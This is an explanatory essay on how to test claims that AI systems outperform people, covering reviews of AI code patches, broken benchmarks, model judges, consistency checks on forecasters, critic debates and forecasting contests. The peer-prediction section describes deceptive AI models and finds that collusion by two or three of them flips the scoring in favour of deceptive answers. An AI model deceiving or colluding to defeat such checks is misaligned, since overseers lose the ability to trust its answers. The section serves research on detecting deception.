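Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models for 95 tasks. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The tests had passed 265 of the patches. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, which they had done for only one of 27 tasks.

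The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so that a model with a rate of 34% counts as having reached 50% of the human level. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, compared with 35 points without it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for how inconsistent their decisions are.

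Not all of those patches were wrong. Maintainers rejected some because the code was verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. Projects want code that their members can maintain, but a patch rejected for these reasons may still fix the bug. Maintainers reported that other patches did not solve the problem or broke something else. Only in these cases were the tests wrong about correctness.

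The study put the AI systems at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. It also helped them, because METR told the maintainers not to require new tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller today. More recent evidence is consistent with the study's findings but less direct. *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by the software company Hyrax, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 13% on the hardest part of a benchmark that measures whether maintainers would merge a patch. The tasks in that part were chosen for their difficulty, so the score is weak evidence about performance on ordinary tasks.

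The maintainers in METR's study did not know who had written what, so prejudice against AI-written code probably does not explain the result. Such prejudice does exist, however. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed developers on how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed automatic checks. For added tests, 79.5% were willing if a person had written them and 61.5% if an AI had. The gap for documentation was about as large. A study that revealed who had written each change would therefore have measured attitudes as well as quality.

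#### Tests that are too strict or too weak

The tests may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The first review found 200 broken tasks and the second found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

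Some tests are too strict, or not complete in the terms used earlier. They check for details that aren't in the instructions, so they reject code that follows the instructions fully and make systems look worse than they are. Other tests are too weak, or not sound, and make systems look better than they are by accepting partial solutions. Correcting a score requires knowing how many tasks have each fault.

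The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, a system that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Those passes are poor evidence of skill, because a weak test may have let an incomplete solution through or the system may have guessed an unstated requirement.

Tests that AI agents write for their own code can be even weaker evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines patches in which agents tried to speed up slow programs. Only one in nine included a performance test. In most of the merged patches with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence of an improvement. SWE-bench avoids this problem by including tests that the old code fails.

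### Graders of open-ended work

Many jobs produce something that neither an answer key nor a test can grade, such as a design or a video. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. Human judges compare the AI system's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index appeared. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

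Unlike an answer key, this method allows a system to beat the professional it is compared with, because the professional's work does not define the right answer. The score counts ties as successes, so a second, equally skilled freelancer who did all the projects would be expected to score at least 50%, and more if there were any ties. A score of 41.3% is therefore still below the level of a typical professional on this index, although the system may already be useful to someone who can tell which projects it has done well.

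This comparison assumes that the judges are fair and that the original freelancers were typical. If clients had kept only unusually good work, a second freelancer would score below 50%. The index also doesn't measure performance against the best professionals, which would need a separate comparison.

#### How far to trust a model judge

When a model judge grades the answers, its *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, matters most for a superhuman claim. Even a seemingly tolerable rate can greatly inflate the score on hard problems, where most answers are wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 of 1,000 problems correctly, and its judge accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 280 answers, including 180 wrong ones, so the system scores 28% instead of 10%.

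Something like this happened with Aletheia's work on Erdős problems, where experts found fundamental flaws in over two thirds of the solutions they read after an AI check had accepted them. This shows that most of what a model judge accepts can be wrong. Calculating the check's false acceptance rate would also require knowing how many flawed solutions it had rejected.

Judges do better on easier material. In the FaithSieve experiment, GPT-5.4 on its own judged about 72% of the olympiad proofs correctly, even though it also had to locate the first error in each invalid proof.

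In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents and engineers looked for faults in the same professional software tasks. For the kinds of fault that the agents reported, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about tests that are too weak, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents' review in only 4.1%. OpenAI considers the agents' labelling conservative, because the engineers more often marked a task as faulty in several ways. But weak tests let wrong code pass, so missing them has the same effect as a high false acceptance rate.

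The engineers' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. The engineers formed their own opinions first but could then read the AI's analysis, which may have led them to agree with it more often. They reviewed only the tasks that the automatic filter had flagged, so nobody knows how many faults went unnoticed in the other 445 tasks.

### Which people the system outperformed

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score for their AI system. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, so a system with a perfect score did better than about 99% of the contestants and as well as the other 1%. The contest cannot show whether a system is better than those seven, because nobody can score above the maximum. It also compares the systems with very talented school students, not professional mathematicians.

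The Olympiad is still one of the better human baselines because hundreds of motivated people take it under the same rules and the full distribution of their scores is public. In 2025 the official judges also marked some AI solutions by the criteria they used for the students. Epoch AI recommends this approach for other fields, and suggests, for example, that AI systems could enter a short-story contest or submit articles to a law review.

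A forum post, *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, criticizes benchmarks for usually reporting human performance as a single average, which does not show how many people a system outperforms. Suppose people average 50 points, their scores follow a bell curve, and a system scores 60. The system is better than about 69% of people if the standard deviation is 20 points, but about 98% if it is 5 points. Anyone who calculated the average must have had the individual scores, so publishing them would take little extra work. The post notes that a minority of benchmarks give separate figures for ordinary people and experts, which helps.

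A human baseline also depends on how many people took the test, how they were chosen and paid, and what time and tools they had. Informal tests often don't report most of these details. Epoch AI gave AI systems a photograph of furniture parts and the assembly manual, and asked in which step each part was first used. The best models scored around 40%. Epoch acknowledges that it has no strong human baseline for this task, only light experiments suggesting that people can do it in well under half an hour. If a later model scored 95%, those experiments would not show whether it had outperformed people.

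## Looking for contradictions and errors when the answer is unknown

Answer keys, tests and judges depend on somebody knowing what a good answer looks like. When nobody does, people can sometimes still show that a system is wrong. If a shop assistant adds up the same receipt twice and gets two different totals, at least one of them is wrong, and the customer can tell without doing the sum.

Fluri and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. The checker picks inputs that satisfy a relation *P*, chosen so that the correct answers must satisfy a relation *Q*. If the system's answers violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong. In the receipt example, *P* is that the two inputs are the same, and *Q* is that the two totals are equal. Programmers have long tested software this way and call it *metamorphic testing*.

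In forecasting, for example, exactly one of an event and its negation will happen (*P*), so their probabilities must add up to 100% (*Q*). If a model gives the event 60% and its negation 55%, the total is 115%. The checker can't tell which figure is wrong, because the right pair could be 60% and 40%, 45% and 55%, or 10% and 90%. But at least one forecast must be off by at least 7.5 points, since the closest consistent pair is 52.5% and 47.5%.

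The proof fails if *P* is wrong. For example, if one question asks whether a government will fall "before the summer" and the other whether it will last "until June", both answers could be yes. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three older language models, which failed 18% of them on average, but warns that the ambiguity of language makes false alarms hard to avoid.

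### The first experiments: chess, forecasts and bail

In 2023 few systems outside games were better than people, so Fluri's team began with chess. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position should leave its rating the same. For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who is winning. The table gives the share of positions where the rating changed by more than a given amount.

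| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

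Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela gave Black no chance.

A chess player objected online that Leela was not superhuman in these tests, because it examined only 400 positions (called nodes) before each evaluation. On the player's computer, Leela found the winning move in both versions of one published example after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. One of the researchers replied that an outside test had put a 2021 version of Leela at a human rating of roughly 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000, above any rating a person has reached. The player then agreed that the engine was almost certainly superhuman at hundreds of nodes. Still, searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and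 6.6.

The engine can therefore be better than every human player and still misjudge individual positions badly. A contradiction shows that at least one of a system's answers is wrong, but it doesn't disprove the claim that the system is better than people, who contradict themselves too.

The second experiment asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. Fluri and colleagues scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2. The forecasts of 60% and 55% would score 0.15.

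| Check | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The researchers suggest that complicated checks like the last one might keep exposing failures as models improve. But the scoring exaggerates the contrast. Bayes' rule gives two ways to calculate the probability that two events both happen, and the score is the square root of the difference between the two results. A gap of just over 4 percentage points therefore counts as a strong violation, while the probabilities of an event and its negation have to add up to more than 20 points above or below 100% to count as one.

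Fluri's team also tried to fix one kind of inconsistency by having GPT-4 consider each question together with its opposite. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training a system to pass a known set of checks may therefore not make it more consistent in general.

In the legal experiment, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects based on their criminal records. The researchers then made some records better and others worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to one with a worse record. People who disagree about who deserves bail can still agree that this is a mistake. A second legal model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its "no violation"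 predictions. Rewording a random fact reversed far fewer. A targeted search can thus find many more contradictions than random testing, so a low failure rate on random tests is weak evidence of reliability.

### Measuring inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

These early scores used a different formula for each check, which made them hard to compare. A follow-up paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), puts ten checks on a common scale by measuring how much money someone could make by exploiting the contradiction.

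A forecast of 60% can be treated as a price of 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. At 60% and 55%, a trader could sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.15 and would have to pay out exactly $1 whatever happened. This is an *arbitrage*, a set of bets with a guaranteed profit. At fixed prices the trader could repeat it forever, so Paleka and colleagues assume that prices move as the trader bets. For a probability *p* for an event and *q* for its negation, the guaranteed profit is then

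−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Forecasts of 60% and 55% give a profit of about 0.023. The researchers count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, and forecasts of 50% and 60% are roughly at that threshold. The formula gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% give a profit of 0.057, although their sum misses 100% by 10 points, as does the sum of 50% and 60%.

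By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues used questions that had already resolved, so they could compare inconsistency with accuracy. One set of questions came from forecasting sites and the other from news articles. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), where lower is better. A correlation near 1 between inconsistency and Brier score means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

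| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | Would a system that always says 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Different wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| "*A* or *B*" is at least as likely as either alone, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| The chance of *A*, times the chance of *B* given *A*, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
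| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The check on conditional probabilities was a good guide to accuracy, but some of the other checks were useless. Part of the correlation between the checks and accuracy arises because better models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for the ten checks combined. The study also covered only a few models.

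A system that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, even though its answers contain no information about the future. It fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. A slightly more complex system could pass all ten checks, also without any information about the future, by treating every event as a separate coin toss. It would give a 25% probability to two events both happening and 75% to at least one of them happening.

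Adding more consistency checks cannot rule out forecasts that are consistent but absurd. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using a theorem by Bruno de Finetti to evaluate AI. According to the theorem, no one can make a guaranteed profit by betting against a set of forecasts if and only if some assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes fits every forecast. That assignment can be absurd. For example, someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is consistent.

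The theorem makes it possible to test every logical consequence of a set of forecasts at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this with 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They divided a share's possible return on the next day into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of these ranges, each in a separate conversation. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% when asked about the two ranges together.

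Andrews and Sarkar calculate the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked at fixed prices. This equals the smallest possible error of the worst forecast in the set, which is 7.5 points for the pair of 60% and 55%. This minimum error averaged 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. A contradiction therefore always proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but it may prove only a trivial error.

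The ranking by consistency closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. However, the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models may have learned the actual share prices in training. GPT-OSS-120B was also more consistent than the newer Claude and GPT models, so the test does not simply track general ability.

Small changes to the questions greatly affected the consistency of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning made them less consistent, and the most harmful irrelevant remarks increased the inconsistency about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one conversation almost eliminated the inconsistency. A checker should therefore ask related questions separately, because a system that is given them together can make its answers agree without making them more accurate.

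Attempts to improve accuracy through consistency have had little success. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. It improved on the checks it was adjusted for, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Improving consistency by training for accuracy works somewhat better. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model on the outcomes of past events reduced its arbitrage violations by 15% overall, although its violations on the negation check rose by 46%.

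Simple checks also stop separating good systems from bad ones once most systems pass them. This happened in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where most models did very well on two basic kinds of consistency in forecasting.

### Critics that have to point to an error

An answer can be wrong without contradicting any other answer. To find such errors, Marro and colleagues use Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, in which AI models criticise each other's work and people judge only the specific errors the models allege.

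1. One model, the author, writes a question and its own answer.
2. A second model, the answerer, can object that the question is badly posed or that the author's answer is wrong. If the objection succeeds, the question is dropped.
3. The answerer submits its own answer or gives up.
4. The author accepts the answer or alleges a specific fault, such as a counterexample or a missing step.
5. The two models debate the allegation for up to five turns each, and a panel of other models votes on it. If the panel is not unanimous, a person decides.
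6. The answer counts as correct unless an allegation against it succeeds.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, the conference version of the paper, compares this to a trial in which the court accepts an answer because no challenger has shown it is wrong. The method suits mathematics, where a short piece of evidence can often expose an error in a long argument. It would work much less well for a business strategy.

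To rank the models, the researchers estimate a strength *s* for each answerer and a difficulty *d* for each question, so nobody has to judge beforehand how hard a question is. An answerer succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*s* − *d*)), which is 50% when *s* equals *d* and 73% when *s* is one unit higher.

The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and one question per model in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The ranking used 1,897 of the 2,464 pairings of a question with an answerer. Its correlations with rankings from three mathematics competitions were between 0.82 and 0.85, which is encouraging. But the models differed greatly in ability, and a fairly crude test can distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-5.2.

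Human judges decided too few cases to affect the result much. Authors alleged faults in 618 answers, but only 44 of these disputes reached a person, about 2% of the cases in the ranking. The ranking could hardly have changed much whoever decided them, and it barely changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges. This is therefore weak support for the conclusion Marro and colleagues draw from it, that people could judge systems more capable than themselves.

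#### Errors that no critic sees

The method's weakness is that a wrong answer counts as correct if no critic notices the error. In the experiment, each answer's only critic was the model that had written the question. Of the 1,226 answers that counted as correct, 1,201 (98%) did so only because their one critic raised no objection.

Missed errors can even reverse a ranking. Let *a* be the share of a system's answers that are right and *f* the share of its errors that the critic finds. If the critic's false allegations all fail, the system's score is

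*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*).

If a system's score is the share of its answers in which a critic finds no error, a less accurate system can score higher. A system that is right 80% of the time scores 90% if the critic finds half of its errors. A system that is right only 70% of the time scores 97% if its errors are subtler and the critic finds a tenth of them. This could easily happen with a superhuman system, because its mistakes may be harder to see than a weaker system's.

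As with proof checkers, adding critics would help only if they missed different errors. Researchers could estimate *f* by planting known errors in some answers, as Amazon did when it hid claims with known answers among those it gave to its specialists. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the critics look better than they are.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that future critics may refute an answer that today's critics could not. A successful allegation of a fault is much stronger evidence than surviving criticism, as long as the judge can verify the fault, because a valid counterexample refutes a claim permanently, however weak the critic that found it.

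### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

A different approach, *peer prediction*, rewards answers that help predict what other models will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt it from economics in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

In a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the method with a puzzle from a 1982 American college admissions test, which asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, and so did the person who set the question, but the answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds an extra turn. Somebody who knows this can guess that others will say three, while somebody who says three will expect everyone else to agree. An observer who can't solve the puzzle can therefore identify the better solver by asking people to predict each other's answers.

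With AI models, the models being scored take turns as Alice and Bob, while one or more separate models, which are not ranked, make the predictions. A predicting model estimates the probability of Bob's answer before and after reading Alice's. Alice's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If her answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, her score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, her score is about -0.7.

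The method relies on the assumption that all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. Under that assumption, a model cannot expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that this guarantee approximately holds without the assumption if the group of models is large and varied and their starting beliefs do not differ too much. The guarantee covers only honesty, so if every model sincerely believes that the circle turns three times, none of them loses points for being wrong.

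The researchers tested the method on about 37,000 questions, using the known answers only to check its results. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.75 for physics, but only 0.02 for the humanities. For general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Without an answer key, a user would not know which of these cases applied to a new subject.

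The method often detected deception better when the predicting model was much weaker than the others. Qiu's team explains that a weak model cannot work out the answer alone, so it depends more on the text it is given, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more. An ordinary model judge did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

Collusion is a more serious problem. In one test with four models, the scores favoured honest answers when one model was deceptive, but deceptive answers when two or three were. The method resisted collusion better with a smaller predicting model, but it is not guaranteed to do so in general. Even without deception, models trained on similar data could produce a similar majority by repeating the same falsehood.

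The method also gives a model no reason to reveal information that no other model has, because that information will not help predict the other models' answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a group so large and varied that a model can never be sure it is the only one with the information. That would not help with a system far ahead of all the others, because its most valuable answers would be those no other system could give.

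## Claims that only later outcomes can settle

Critics and consistency checks can expose some mistakes as soon as a system makes a forecast, and inconsistency is sometimes an early sign of inaccuracy. But people have to wait for the outcomes, sometimes for months, to find out how good the forecasts were. Similarly, it may take millions of miles of driving to establish how safe a driverless car is, and a series of laboratory experiments to find out whether a newly designed protein works.

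### Scoring a probability

A single outcome rarely refutes a probability. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been right, because three in ten such events should fail to happen. A fair test therefore needs many questions and a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe.

The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, is such a rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. The table shows her expected score for different forecasts. Lower scores are better.

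| Her forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Her expected Brier score is best when she reports 70%, her real belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. The last column uses the plain difference between forecast and outcome, and under that rule she would do best by claiming to be certain.

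A contest that rewards only the top places can undo this. Someone who needs to overtake hundreds of rivals may gain by exaggerating, because exaggeration usually leads to a low rank but occasionally to first place.

### The Metaculus contests of 2026

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, runs a seasonal Cup open to both people and AI systems. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that this was the first time an AI had won.

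Luck may explain the winners' lead over the best people, since a Cup has only about fifty questions (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). The order was also still changing near the end. On 20 August, people held second and third place on the leaderboard, between AI systems in first and fourth (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The Cup is good evidence that the best AI systems are now among the best forecasters, but weak evidence that they are better than the best people.

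Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same questions as a team of ten AI forecasting programs, or bots. In spring 2026 the two teams shared 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval spring results*, Metaculus's report on that season, says that the organisers picked the ten bots by their scores on other questions. Picking them by their scores on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those questions.

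For an event that happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 50%, and it happens, the bots gain 18 points. If it doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities they gave that outcome, 40% and 50%, and the bots lose 22 points. The table gives the bots' average score per question in each tournament.

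| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 |

The summer interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). If the two teams were equally good, a gap of 0.26 points or more would arise by chance about 94% of the time. This is a statistical tie, but it doesn't show that the teams are equal, because the result would also be unsurprising if one team were really several points better.

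The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots was about 12 points behind the professionals. In the summer, four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, down from nine in the spring.

In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. Some of the professionals may also have used AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, notes that professional forecasters use language models and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. Tying with AI-assisted professionals is a stronger result for the bots than tying with unaided ones.

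### How many questions a comparison needs

Let *d* be the true average difference between two forecasters, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next. Over *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. To count as significant at the usual 5% level, it has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting that far, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The number of questions needed is therefore

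*n* = (2.8*s*/*d*)².

The confidence interval for spring 2026 implies that *s* was about 18 points. With that spread, a comparison would need the following numbers of questions.

| True difference per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | About 100 |
| 2.5 points | About 400 |
| 1.25 points (the spring gap) | About 1,600 |
| 0.26 points (the summer gap) | About 38,000 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. At roughly 100 shared questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take more than five years, and by then both the bots and the people would have changed. The earlier results needed far less data. In the second quarter of 2025, about 35 questions would have been enough, because the bots were 20 points behind and the spread was only about 42 points.

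#### Correlated questions

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If ten questions ask about the prices of oil, gas, petrol and similar goods in the same month, one war could decide most of them. A forecaster who guesses correctly about the war would then get most of the questions right from a single guess.

If questions come in groups of *m*, and the differences within a group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only

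*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 100 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 18. Anyone who treats them as 100 independent questions will get a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions in its bot tournament to limit this problem.

#### Leaked answers

To avoid waiting for outcomes, developers often use *backtesting*, which means testing a system on past events while trying to hide what happened next. This fails if the model learned the outcome in training or finds it through a web search. Asking the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably fix the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that still found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore what they knew and models that didn't know the outcomes.

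In September 2024 Long Phan and colleagues presented a forecasting system called 539 as superhuman. As *AI forecasting in 2026* recounts, it had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the site's human crowd. Critics soon raised several objections:

- The system may have seen later information, because of confusion about the model's cutoff date and wrong dates in Google's index.
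- The developers had adjusted the system's probabilities with a formula that corrects for over- or underconfidence (*Platt scaling*), but had not adjusted the crowd's. Without this step the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.
- The researcher Danny Halawi informally tested the system on other questions and did not get the same result.

The lead was also tiny, at 0.0018. If the system's average score on an ordinary question was about 0.095, four leaked answers among the 177 would have been enough to produce it. Even with no leaks, and a spread of only 0.05 in the per-question differences, confirming a lead that small would take about 6,000 questions.

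Live contests such as the Cup prevent leaks because the outcomes don't exist yet. But nobody can run a thousand live questions overnight, and most contest questions are about the next few months. Matching professionals on petrol prices for April doesn't show that a bot can match them on the state of the world in 2040.

### Comparisons with superforecasters

ForecastBench, a live benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who stood out in past forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

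In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports ForecastBench index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and right scores 100. Giving each actual outcome a probability of 68.9% would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. The best people and AI systems are therefore better than guessing but far from perfect.

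The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems answer new ones. Because some questions are much harder than others, the benchmark's comparison relies on an estimate of how the superforecasters would have done on the new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time. As of July, the institute planned to run a new round with superforecasters in the autumn.

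Another weakness is that a system can do well on half of the benchmark by copying the crowd. Those questions come from prediction markets, where the price of a bet reflects the crowd's estimate, and ForecastBench gives that price to the forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August had scored worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters. The correction is needed because, if all 527 were exactly as good as the price, luck alone would make about 26 look significantly better. The two that came closest were the superforecasters and the leading AI system, from the company Cassi. Their near-tie on these questions may therefore reflect the crowd's knowledge more than their own.

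Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes the parity claim, arguing that an AI tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It cites Metaculus's earlier finding that professionals had won every comparison "by a large margin", but that was no longer true in 2026.

Some people point to profits instead. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. Beating a market is a demanding test, because the people on the other side lose money when they are wrong. But $35 has to double only about sixteen times to reach $2 million, and if 65,000 people each bet everything on sixteen coin tosses, on average one of them would win every toss. A full trading record would show whether the profit came from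 a few large gambles or from thousands of small bets, which luck could hardly explain.

By November, the same writer considered AI equal to or better than top human forecasters on traditional questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander, 2026). The contests provide much stronger evidence that AI is equal than that it is better. He also asks whether the success will extend to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Waiting does not fully answer such a question, because if the Democrats win, people see whether the market crashes but not what would have happened after a defeat.

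### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether they were right. They predict where a storm's centre will be at a given time, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Forecasters and AI models predict the same storms, so their errors can be compared without adjusting for difficulty. No model can have been trained on the answer, because the forecast is made before the outcome is known.

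A Google DeepMind model published in August 2026 makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model's forecasts with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. Through 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and had predicted storms' strength about as well.

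This is one of the best-supported claims of better-than-human forecasting, because the official forecasts come from leading specialists and cover the same events. The specialists could also consult AI models, which the center has used since June 2025. But a season contains less information than the number of forecasts suggests. If ten storms each produce twenty forecasts and the correlation within a storm is 0.5, then by the earlier formula those 200 forecasts are worth about 19 independent ones. That can be enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. Part of a single season may also have unusually favourable storms, though each new season provides another test.

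### Failures too rare to count

Some claims concern events that hardly ever happen. Suppose a system has completed *n* trials without a failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate. The probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level, set this probability to 5%:

1. (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms, *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
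3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

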